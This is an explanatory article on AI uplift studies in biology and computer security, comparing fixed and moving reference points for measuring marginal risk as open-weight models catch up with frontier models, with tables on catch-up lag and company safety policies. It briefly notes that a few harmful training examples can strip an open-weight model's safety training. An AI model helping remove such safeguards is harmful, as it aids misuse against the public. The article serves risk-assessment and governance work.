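# Updating AI uplift findings as open-weight models catch up

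## What an uplift finding says and why it ages

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how much better people do a task with an AI model than without one. Researchers usually run it as a randomized controlled trial, in which they randomly assign participants to work with or without the model and compare the two groups' results on the same task. Many of these studies concern biology or computer security. AI developers and governments want to know whether a model would help an untrained person make a dangerous virus or break into a network, and the answer affects decisions about how to release the model.

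An uplift finding applies to the time of the study. Other models keep improving afterward, including those anyone can download for free, which trail the best commercial models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A figure that described a model's danger well in June may therefore describe it badly by December, even if the study contained no mistakes.

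### The same task with and without a model

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of novices in a working biology laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had internet access, and 77 also had the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main measure was the share who finished the three central steps: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

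The uplift is the difference between those two shares, here minus 1.4 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But this is fairly weak evidence that the true uplift is zero. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. On cell culture alone, the model group did better (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of conventional significance). In a pooled analysis added afterwards, the team estimated the likely effect on a typical task at 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

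The gap was much clearer for tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices hard biology questions and coding problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with only internet search were right about 5% of the time, while those who also had models were right over 17% of the time, an uplift of about 12 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracies is closer to 3.5. An uplift figure is therefore ambiguous unless it is quoted with the type of measure used.

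Uplift is how much access to an AI model improves people's performance on a task, measured against a stated comparison. It can be zero or negative. Others use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI has applied it to the change from one model version to the next, and the UK AI Safety Institute ties it specifically to harmful tasks. The broader definition above is close to the one in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* by Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 16 people with experience running such trials.

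### The control condition and the reference

The control condition is the set of resources a study gives its comparison group. In the laboratory trial, that group could use search engines, YouTube, online textbooks, public databases and forums that they could read but not post to, while firewalls blocked every known AI tool. Other researchers have given their comparison groups human experts or alternative software.

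The choice moves the result. Zhang and colleagues saw no gain on one of their eight sets of problems, a virology design task on which the comparison group scored 0.58 and the model group 0.53. Everyone who attempted that task had received the published paper that describes the central method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper left little for the models to add. (The task also had some faults of execution, including a missing piece of the instructions.)

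The reference is the level of performance against which an uplift figure is stated. Within a single study, it is the comparison group's score. The distinction between the reference and that score matters mainly when someone compares two studies or asks what an old figure means now.

Suppose a team repeats the screen-based experiment in 2027 and lets the comparison group use a free downloadable model, because by then everybody has one. The comparison group gets 17% right, and the group with the newest commercial model gets 20%. The uplift has dropped from 12 points to 3, and a reader who puts the two figures in one chart will wrongly conclude that models have become less helpful, even though people with the best model do better than before. Both studies have a sound control condition, but their uplift figures lack a common reference. Paskov and colleagues make the same distinction between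 control condition and reference, but call the reference a "baseline".

A study's control condition is fixed once the study is finished, but each later reader chooses the reference again, knowingly or not.

### Open-weight and frontier models

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine its output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of them come without the training data and training pipeline. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model through a website or a programming interface.

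A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold for size or computing power, so a model can drop off the frontier without changing as the technology advances. Frontier models are usually closed, but a model can be either one without the other, and Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for open-weight models that approach or match the frontier.

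When a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can patch it, refuse certain users or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this to the copies on other people's computers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has over three million downloads a month and whose release OpenAI cannot reverse. A small number of harmful training examples can also undo an open-weight model's safety training, as Tse and colleagues explain, and one capable team is enough, since it can upload the altered version for everyone else.

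Each release therefore raises the level of help an actor can obtain, and the developer cannot lower it again. Anyone can download the largest open-weight models, but running them takes a lot of computing power and some expertise. Tse and colleagues think the misuse risk from these models lies mainly with well-resourced actors.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed assessing open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to that of technologies people already have. It found that the research at the time was too thin to estimate that risk. Because open-weight releases are permanent, capable free models are now among the existing technologies against which a new model's marginal risk is measured.

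### What changes after a study ends

An uplift figure is performance with the model minus performance without it. Four kinds of change can make either measurement outdated.

Newer models overtake the tested one, sometimes before the study is over. Two came out during the laboratory trial, and Hong and colleagues gave the model group access to both, adding OpenAI's GPT-5 with two weeks left and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the last session. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a small pilot, compared ChatGPT o1 plus the internet with the internet alone. It appeared in December 2025, about six months after participants in the larger trial had started using the newer o3.

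The difference between model generations can be large. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the transcripts of the laboratory trial and found that the mid-2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice. In their comparison, a model from that period recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong assembly method, while a 2026 model got both right. A repeat of the trial with newer models might well find more uplift, but we can't tell from the transcripts, because good advice does not guarantee that a novice's cells survive.

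Meanwhile, the freely available alternatives improve. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI compared it with its own closed frontier model on a test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. The open-weight model scored 1.2 percentage points lower, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that two other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, performed comparably. The comparison group in the laboratory trial represented people without a capable model, but by the time the trial ended that same month, such people could download one that came close, on this test at least, to what the other group had used. The test scored models, not people, so it did not measure how much an open-weight model would have helped a novice in the lab.

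Ordinary search also has AI features now, such as the AI-written summaries Google shows with its results. Both research teams had to keep these summaries from the comparison group. Hong and colleagues used firewalls, and Zhang and colleagues sent participants to Google's "Web" tab. A person at home would have to avoid the summaries on purpose. Internet search without AI used to fairly represent what people would use without the model, but it is starting to exist mainly in experiments. If a team stopped blocking the summaries, it would probably measure a smaller uplift from the same model.

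Finally, people get better at using AI, and they seem to have plenty of room to improve. On one molecular biology test in the screen-based study, models working alone scored 0.49 and novices using models scored 0.25. In the laboratory study, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues expect novices to get more out of models as they become familiar with them, which would raise scores with both closed and open-weight models. It is less clear how much practice would help, because the participants who used the models most did no better at cell culture than the others.

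The central problem in keeping an uplift finding up to date is that free alternatives improve. This is easy to confuse with the arrival of newer models, since both come from the same general progress. But newer models raise the performance people reach with AI help, while better free alternatives raise the baseline subtracted from it.

When a newer model raises the score that people could reach with AI, the old result stays correct for the old model but is too low as a guide to the current frontier, and the remedy is to test a current model. Better free alternatives raise the score that people could reach without the tested model, even if its developer never releases anything again. In the screen-based study, the tested commercial models added 12 points to the 5% that novices scored with search alone. If a free open-weight model one day brings the same novices to 16%, withdrawing the commercial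 models would lower a would-be attacker's success rate by about 1 point, and a decision still based on the 12-point figure would be using a number that is far too high. The danger would not have shrunk, because the attacker would now succeed 16% of the time without any commercial model.

If the closed models of mid-2025 really provided no uplift in the laboratory, then an open-weight model with the same abilities should provide none either. A finding of no uplift therefore remains reassuring until open-weight models surpass those closed models.

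One practical question is how often to repeat a study. The laboratory trial took eight weeks of daily sessions, and Hong and colleagues published it almost six months after the last session, a delay similar to the lag between closed and open-weight models. A team that repeated such a trial for every important release would have little time for other work.

The other question is whether to state the result against a fixed or a moving reference. A fixed reference is the set of resources available on a named date, such as internet search without AI in mid-2025, and it stays the same in every later report. A moving reference is the best alternative available to the relevant actor at the time of reporting. In the imagined 2027 study, the uplift is 15 points over the old search-only score and 3 points over the free model available at the time. Both figures are correct, but they could support opposite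 decisions about the same model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that many small increases in risk, each minor compared with the previous technology, could add up to a substantial one. A fixed reference shows this accumulated increase, which a moving reference hides, but it also counts risk that already existed against each new model.

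## Choosing between a fixed and a moving reference

Total uplift and marginal uplift differ only in what a team subtracts from the tested model's result, so a single equation connects them. Let T be the share of people who succeed with the tested model, F the share who succeed with the fixed reference and M the share who succeed with the moving reference. Total uplift is T − F and marginal uplift is T − M, which gives:

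total uplift = marginal uplift + (M − F)

The term in brackets is the lead that today's alternatives have over the fixed reference. In the example below, M is the score people reach with the best open-weight model, because that model is usually the strongest help an attacker can get without evading a company's safeguards.

The equation holds only if T, M and F describe the same task and the same kind of participant. A team that has measured only two of the three might take the third from another study, but the sum would then mean little.

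### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a team tests a new frontier model on a dangerous task and repeats the test a year later with that year's frontier model.

| | First date | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Success with pre-AI resources (F) | 5% | 5% |
| Success with the best open-weight model (M) | 12% | 22% |
| Success with the new frontier model (T) | 20% | 30% |
| Total uplift (T − F) | 15 points | 25 points |
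| Marginal uplift (T − M) | 8 points | 8 points |
| Ratio to the open-weight score (T ÷ M) | 1.67 | 1.36 |

At the first date, the total uplift is 15 points, of which the tested model adds 8 and the open-weight model already provided 7. A year later the frontier model still adds 8, but the open-weight model provides 17. Someone who followed only the marginal figure would think nothing had changed, even though successes per thousand attempts with a free model had risen from 120 to 220.

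The first frontier model has not changed, and its total uplift is still 15 points. Against the new open-weight model, however, it comes out at 20 minus 22, or minus 2 points. Since nobody has to use the worse of two models, it now adds nothing. (The figure is negative only because the comparison pits one model against the other. People who had both should do about as well as with the better one, and perhaps better still if the two models have different strengths.)

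If the open-weight score rose steadily over the year, it passed 20% after about ten months. The marginal uplift of 8 points therefore equals about ten months of progress at that pace. As long as open-weight models stay ten months behind and the pace holds, every new frontier model will have a marginal uplift of 8 points, regardless of the total uplift.

### Points, ratios and sample sizes

The ratio of the frontier model's score to the open-weight score falls from 1.67 to 1.36, but only because the open-weight score has risen. In both years, giving the frontier model to a thousand people who would otherwise use the free one produces 80 additional successes, so the fall is less reassuring than it looks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating an increase in risk in absolute terms for this reason, with the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse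 than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Odds ratios, such as the headline figure of the screen-based biology study, have the same problem. In the example, the odds ratio against the open-weight model drops from 1.83 to 1.52. Ratios against a fixed reference are also unreliable, because the fixed score is often close to zero and hard to measure precisely. If the true pre-AI score were 2.5% instead of 5%, the first model's ratio would double from 4 to 8, although its total uplift would rise only from 15 to 17.5 points.

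Measuring uplift in points also has a weakness, because once a free model brings people's scores to 95%, no later model can add more than 5 points. A small marginal uplift can mean that the tested model is harmless or that free models already provide nearly all the possible help, and readers can tell which only from the underlying scores.

Marginal uplift is also harder to measure because it is usually smaller than total uplift. With 100 people in each group, the 15 points of total uplift at the first date would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so the team would see a clear effect. The 8 points of marginal uplift would have a margin of about 10, so the team could not rule out zero. For the customary 80% chance of detecting each difference, the team would need roughly 70 people per group for total uplift and 325 per group for marginal uplift. A study with two groups of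 325 would have 650 people, more than four times as many as the 2025 laboratory trial. If a developer runs a small study and reports "no significant marginal uplift", that is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

### Which question each reference suits

Total uplift measures how much danger AI has added altogether since a given date. A government deciding how much to spend on screening synthetic DNA orders needs this figure, because its decision depends on an attacker's chance of success, not on which model the attacker used. Marginal uplift measures how much danger a particular release adds, which is also how much withholding it would prevent.

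A moving reference also depends on which attackers a team has in mind, because their alternatives differ. In the example, the open-weight score rises from 12% to 22% while a closed model that gives 20% is on the market. The new open-weight model adds 2 points for attackers who can get past the closed model's safeguards and 10 points for those who can't. Kapoor and colleagues similarly say that an analyst comparing an open release with access through a company's interface has to check how well the interface's safeguards work and cannot assume that closed models are safer. In this case, a marginal figure that doesn't specify the type of attacker could be off by a factor of five.

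### The 2021 and 2023 reference dates

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company's rules for when a model requires stronger safeguards, used a fixed reference for its weapons threshold. The threshold applied to models that significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To judge whether a model met it, Anthropic compared what such people could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using "2023-level online resources". It assumed that they had funding and up to a year, but no specialized expertise at the start. In a footnote, Anthropic acknowledged that the comparison is hard to make in practice and explained that it chose 2023 because it wanted to know how much risk the current generations of models were creating.

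According to Anthropic (2026), a comprehensive rewrite replaced that version in February 2026, and a May update revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. Anyone citing the 2023 reference should attribute it to version 2.2, and check the current version's wording before describing that reference as Anthropic's present practice.

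OpenAI chose an earlier date, 2021. The April 2025 version of its equivalent rules, the Preparedness Framework, compares the help a model gives novices in biology and chemistry with the help they could get from tools available that year.

The two years between these dates matter because ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. It is also unclear whether a 2023 reference includes modern AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* gives 2023-level technology as an example of a reference without modern AI, while Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, mention a reference in which people have the AI models that were available in 2023. If that year's chatbots would have raised the success rate in the example from 5% to 8%, the first model's total uplift would be 15 points against a reference without them and 12 points against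 a reference with them. A fixed reference therefore needs to list the resources people have, as well as the year.

A second ambiguity is whether the reference means the resources of 2023 or today's resources with the AI removed. Suppose better video tutorials raise the search-only score from 5% to 7% over the year. The new frontier model then has an uplift of 25 points over the old resources and 23 over today's resources without AI, and only the 23 points come from AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, raises the same difficulty as an objection to fixed standards in its report *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, noting that real threats change over time for reasons that may be unrelated to AI. A team that blocks AI tools in a new study uses today's internet without AI as its reference, so if it labels the result "relative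 to 2021", it assumes that the rest of the internet has stayed equally useful.

### The marginal-risk framework and who uses it

Kapoor and colleagues did much to popularize the moving reference by setting out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models. The analyst first identifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The second and third steps are to establish how much risk exists without open models and which defenses are already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, given those defenses. The fifth step is to assess how easily society could defend itself against the new risk, and the sixth is to state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

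Two cases from early 2024 show how much marginal risk depends on the tools and defenses that already exist. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws, because hackers had long had automated tools for this and defenders could use AI models too. They reached the opposite verdict on fake sexual images of real people. Image editing software could already produce such pictures, but open image models let people without any skill make them of a specific person on an ordinary laptop or phone, and few defenses were available. The verdict on software flaws depended partly on the absence of any known case of malicious users automating the search with open models. A finding like this can go out of date quickly, so nobody should quote it now without checking both the models and the defenses again.

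An uplift study supplies evidence only for the fourth step of this framework, on whether people with the model do better than people without it. If a model raises people's success rate at a laboratory task by 8 points, the increase in actual risk still depends on how many people would try, what else they would need and who might stop them. Kapoor and colleagues also note that the framework cannot weigh a release's benefits against its marginal risk, and that it only works for dangers someone has already thought of.

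Nor does it require a moving reference. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with other situations, including hypothetical ones, as well as with the status quo. In practice most people who took up the term have compared new models with whatever is available. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report adopted the concept of marginal risk, and AI companies have written it into their safety rules. Of the thirteen organizations that had published such rules by October 2025, Williams and colleagues found at least six that refer, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. This is what those six used in 2025:

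| Developer | Comparison in its 2025 rules |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | Currently available tools and information, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Other publicly available research and existing tools, such as internet search |
| Meta | Existing tools and resources, including other frontier models |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust security if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
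| Anthropic | 2023 online resources for the weapons threshold, but may lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | 2021 tools for the biology and chemistry threshold, but may lower safeguards if a rival releases a similar model without comparable ones |

Anthropic and OpenAI thus used both kinds of reference. They measured a model's danger against a fixed reference, then let other developers' behavior influence how strongly they would protect the model. Someone who reads only the threshold could easily think these policies use only a fixed reference.

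*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of a shared reference among the field's unsolved problems and classifies it as mainly a failure of implementation. Older industries often avoid needing a reference by setting limits on absolute risk. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can confidently calculate such a figure for an AI-assisted biological attack because, as Williams and colleagues point out, catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. Measuring a difference is more feasible, but it requires choosing a reference to measure against.

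### The boiling frog objection

Critics of moving references call a series of small, unnoticed increases in danger the "boiling frog problem". The Frontier Model Forum calls it "risk creep".

In the worked example, an open-weight model first raises the best available success rate from 5% to 12%. A frontier model then raises it to 20%, the next open-weight model to 22%, and the next frontier model to 30%. The steps are 7, 8, 2 and 8 points. None of these releases would trigger a rule that called for stronger safeguards whenever a release added 10 points or more, although people would have become six times as likely to succeed. If the same pace continued, five years after the first date the newest frontier model would give a 70% success rate and the best open-weight model 62%. Total uplift would be 65 points, and marginal uplift would still be 8.

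As a matter of arithmetic, a marginal figure on its own does not show accumulated danger. People disagree about whether judging releases by that figure also causes the danger to accumulate.

Williams and colleagues think a moving reference could weaken safeguards when companies compare themselves with competitors. If each company is allowed to relax its safeguards once a rival has done so, the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone, and a single defector could trigger a quick race to the bottom. Even without a defector, safeguards could erode through many small concessions that each look harmless. The problem gets worse if companies count models that their rivals have yet to release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each developer might then act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. These arguments are plausible, but they rest on incentives and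 the wording of company policies. Williams and colleagues do not document companies lowering their safeguards in this way.

Companies can reply that stricter safeguards on their own model prevent little harm once a model with the same abilities and weaker protection is available. Anthropic justified its provision in version 2.2 on the grounds that the company would be responsible for only a small increase in risk. Both companies also attached conditions. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation. OpenAI would have to confirm the rival's release rigorously, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

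The last of OpenAI's conditions, that its protections stay stronger than the rival's, still ties its standard to the weakest developer's. If that developer dropped its protections altogether, almost any protections would meet the condition. OpenAI would then be constrained mainly by the requirement not to increase overall risk, and the company itself would judge whether it had met that requirement.

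A developer could also set a floor that doesn't depend on anyone else. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in London, describes protections in the rewritten policy that Anthropic commits to whatever its competitors do. Models that reach the policy's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons keep at least its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters on dangerous conversations, limits on access and security against theft. Such a floor prevents one developer's safeguards from eroding, but it doesn't change the open-weight score, which in the example accounts for 17 of the 25 points by the second year.

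For that, someone would have to look at the open-weight releases themselves. For attackers whom safeguards keep from using closed models, the relevant steps in the example are from 5% to 12% and from 12% to 22%, or 7 and 10 points. The 10-point rule would catch the second open-weight release if the analyst were considering these attackers. A moving reference can therefore detect some of the accumulation, but if a developer released two updates of 5 points each, both would fall below the limit.

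European transport regulation closes this gap by allowing no increase in risk. Ziosi and colleagues explain that it uses a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB (roughly "globally at least as good"), under which a new system may pose no more risk than the existing state of the art. The reference can therefore move only toward lower risk. Applied literally to AI, the rule would block any unprotected model that gave an attacker more help than the free ones do, including both frontier models in the example. I doubt developers would accept this. A softer version would cap the sum of all increases since a fixed date, but somebody would have to keep measuring total uplift.

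*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which kind of reference they are using, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. It does not ask them to give up moving references. Stating the kind of reference would take little effort and would help even on its own, since the paper's review found company policies inconsistent on this point.

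### Whether a fixed reference blames the wrong developer

The opposite objection to a fixed reference is that it holds one developer responsible for help that is already public. Imagine a company that finishes a model a year after the first date, and the model brings people to 22%, the same as the best open-weight model. Its total uplift is 17 points and its marginal uplift is zero. If a rule restricted every model with a total uplift above 15 points, the company would have to restrict its model while anyone could download an equivalent. Legitimate users would lose some use of the model, and attackers would use the open-weight one instead. The Frontier Model Forum makes a commercial version of this argument. It says that fixed standards could handicap careful developers when others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that developers may be unable to keep to those standards unless the whole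 industry is bound by them.

The complaint is right about the effect of withholding that model, provided that attackers would use the free one instead. Williams and colleagues identify three conditions for this. Attackers must know that the alternative exists and what it can do. They must be able to switch to it easily, which is doubtful for someone used to a chatbot who would need to run an open-weight model on powerful computers. And the two models must not be more useful together than either is alone, which Williams and colleagues consider unlikely because models with different strengths can complement each other. If any of these conditions fails, a company whose model appears to provide no marginal uplift is still adding some danger.

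These conditions are easier to check for open-weight models than for closed ones. A company that compares its model with a closed rival has to estimate the rival's abilities from published results and guess at safeguards that may be secret. It can download an open-weight model and test it directly, as OpenAI did with two before releasing gpt-oss-120b, and it can assume that a determined attacker will remove the safety training. The best open-weight model is therefore the easiest moving reference to defend. Williams and colleagues read the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as allowing comparison with open models when companies decide how well to secure a model against theft, but they find it less clear whether the code allows this for safeguards against harmful use.

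A moving reference can also understate companies' responsibility. Suppose two companies release equally capable models on the same day, each bringing people from 22% to 30%. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds nothing beyond the other's, yet together they have added 8 points. Meta's 2025 rules were open to this problem because a model reached the "critical" level only if the threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator could claim that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all the operators liable.

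When the danger is an accident rather than misuse, a developer's marginal risk also looks smaller as the other developers become more dangerous. In the comments on *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong that attacks the concept, one participant reasoned that with three to ten frontier developers, the marginal risk from one of them should be only three to ten times lower than the total. Another objected with the example of three developers whose risks are independent and 80% each. If 80% is each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 99.2%. Without the third developer it would be 96%. The third developer's marginal risk is therefore 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total, even though it has an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe by itself.

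The post compares AI developers to a laboratory with poor security that has a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic. That chance would still be 1% if other laboratories turned out to be just as careless. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that people in biosecurity sometimes reason in marginal terms, since one more laboratory may add comparatively little risk if several already work with a virus. But those laboratories operate under strict government oversight, so someone outside the laboratory tracks the total risk.

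*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* leaves open whether the existing level of risk should include a company's own earlier systems or only those of its competitors. If the company in the example had itself published the open-weight model that gives 22%, counting that model as part of the reference would let the company ignore its own contribution to the risk. Including the model is correct when predicting what the next release will change, since the model is available regardless of who published it, but it would be absurd when judging how much danger the company has caused.

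So the complaint about fixed references is mostly about using total uplift to measure one developer's responsibility, a purpose it doesn't suit. Anyone who has all three scores can use the equation to separate the uplift the new model adds from the uplift free models already provide. In the second year of the example, a developer could report that people succeed 30% of the time with its new model, 22% with the best free one and 5% with the resources of the fixed date. If the free model is a full substitute for the new one, withholding the new model could prevent at most 8 of the 25 percentage points of total uplift. Reducing the other 17 would take defenses that work against models already in circulation.

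## Measuring how far open-weight models have caught up

To state marginal uplift for a finished study, researchers have to estimate how well people would now do with the best open-weight model. Repeating the study with that model would take months, so most people begin by comparing the models themselves on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. Published estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from three to ten months. These estimates cover different skills and use different rules for when one model has caught up with another. The best-known estimates also measure lag, but readers of an uplift study usually need the time to match.

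### Lag and time to match

An open-weight model's lag is the time since a closed model first reached the same level. A closed model's time to match is the time from its release until an open-weight model equals it. The two measures can differ because the best closed models improve in jumps, with weeks or months of little change in between. They would be equal if the best closed models improved a little every day.

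The research organization Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, scores 150.0. The first open-weight model to beat it was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which came out on April 20, 2026 and scored 151.6. Open-weight models therefore took 256 days, or about eight and a half months, to match GPT-5.

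On the day of its release, however, Kimi K2.6 had a lag of only five months. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro had edged the closed record up to 150.2 in October, and no closed model reached 151.6 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) on November 18. Kimi K2.6 arrived 153 days after that. The remaining 103 days are the stretch between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, when the closed frontier hardly moved. In general:

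time to match = lag at release + time the closed frontier took to reach the open-weight model's score

The same calculation for other closed models that held the record at their release gives very uneven results:

| Closed model | Score | First open-weight model to beat it | Time to match | Lag of that open-weight model at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.0 | Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024) | 16.3 months | 1.1 months |
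| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 128.9 | Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024) | 2.3 months | 1.1 months |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 136.0 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 4.3 months | 1.1 months |
| o1 (December 2024) | 142.8 | Qwen3-235B, July version (July 2025) | 7.2 months | 3.3 months |
| o3 (April 2025) | 147.3 | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 9.4 months | 5.7 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 8.4 months | 5.0 months |
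| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 153.5 | None by May 28, 2026 | Over 6 months | |

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B passed GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the same day. An uplift study of GPT-4 could have appeared a year after the model's release and still described help that no open-weight model offered. A study of GPT-4o would have had to appear within about ten weeks to do the same. The average catch-up time would have misled readers of both studies. Since a study names the model it tested, readers can look up how long open-weight models took to match that model.

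Lag also depends on the day someone measures it. It grows until the next open-weight release and then drops, so a figure calculated on the day of a release shows the lag at its lowest. On Epoch's scores, the best open-weight model was 9.4 months behind on January 26, 2026. The next day Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, and the lag fell to 5.7 months. It was back up to 8.4 months by April 19, the day before Kimi K2.6 cut it to five months.

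### What counts as a match

Epoch's own headline figure is an average lag of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. The published scores give about seven months over the same period if an open-weight model has to reach a closed model's score. Most of the difference comes from how Epoch deals with uncertainty in the scores, which is large:

| Model | Weights | Released | Score | Confidence interval |
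|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, July version | Open | July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3 to 153.0 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 150.0 | 146.4 to 157.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | November 2025 | 153.5 | 150.8 to 161.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1 to 154.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April 2026 | 158.2 | 155.4 to 165.8 |

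Kimi K2.6 scores 1.6 points higher than GPT-5, but their intervals mostly overlap. Kimi K2.5 may have already matched GPT-5 in January, which would shorten the time open-weight models took to catch up from 8.4 months to 5.7. However, overlap alone is too weak a test, because the interval for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which came out two weeks before GPT-5, also includes GPT-5's score of 150.

To account for uncertainty in its scores, Epoch repeatedly draws new random samples from its collection of benchmark results and recalculates every model's score. Two models' scores tend to rise and fall together across these samples, so the difference between them is more certain than their separate intervals suggest. Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the samples. It then measures how long ago the frontier was last at a level the open-weight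 model had plausibly reached. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, Epoch puts the average lag at six months, slightly below the seven months that the published scores give.

The lenient rule works well as an early warning because it flags every model that might have caught up. But it is a poor basis for claiming that a closed model adds nothing to what attackers already have, since an open-weight model can pass it while scoring below the closed model in 95% of the samples. Anyone using the index in a study should choose the rule before looking at the scores.

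Epoch AI also revises old scores. In October 2025, it put the average lag since January 2023 at three months, or about 7 index points, which it described as similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In the May 2026 edition, those two models are 2.7 points apart. The July 2025 version of Kimi K2 rose from 134.8 to 140.6 between the editions, while GPT-5 stayed at 150. Scores from different editions are therefore not comparable, and tracking the gap over time requires recalculating the earlier dates from the newest table.

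Epoch says its method may understate the gap because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and because the leading closed developers do not always release their best models. Unreleased models can make the true lag longer than the measured one, but they don't change how long it takes an open-weight model to match the model tested in a study.

### Why the published estimates disagree

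The most detailed estimates of the gap between open-weight and frontier models are for computer security. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) is the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) first public analysis of this gap. It tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards institute, covers software, mathematics and science as well as security. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* added a figure from a separate cyber index, on which the newer GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model. An analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong separated public benchmarks from private ones, whose tasks are secret.

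| Source | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on 70 short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on cyber benchmarks | About 4 months |
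| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 across all fields | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| LessWrong analysis | 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months (public), 8 to 10 (private) |

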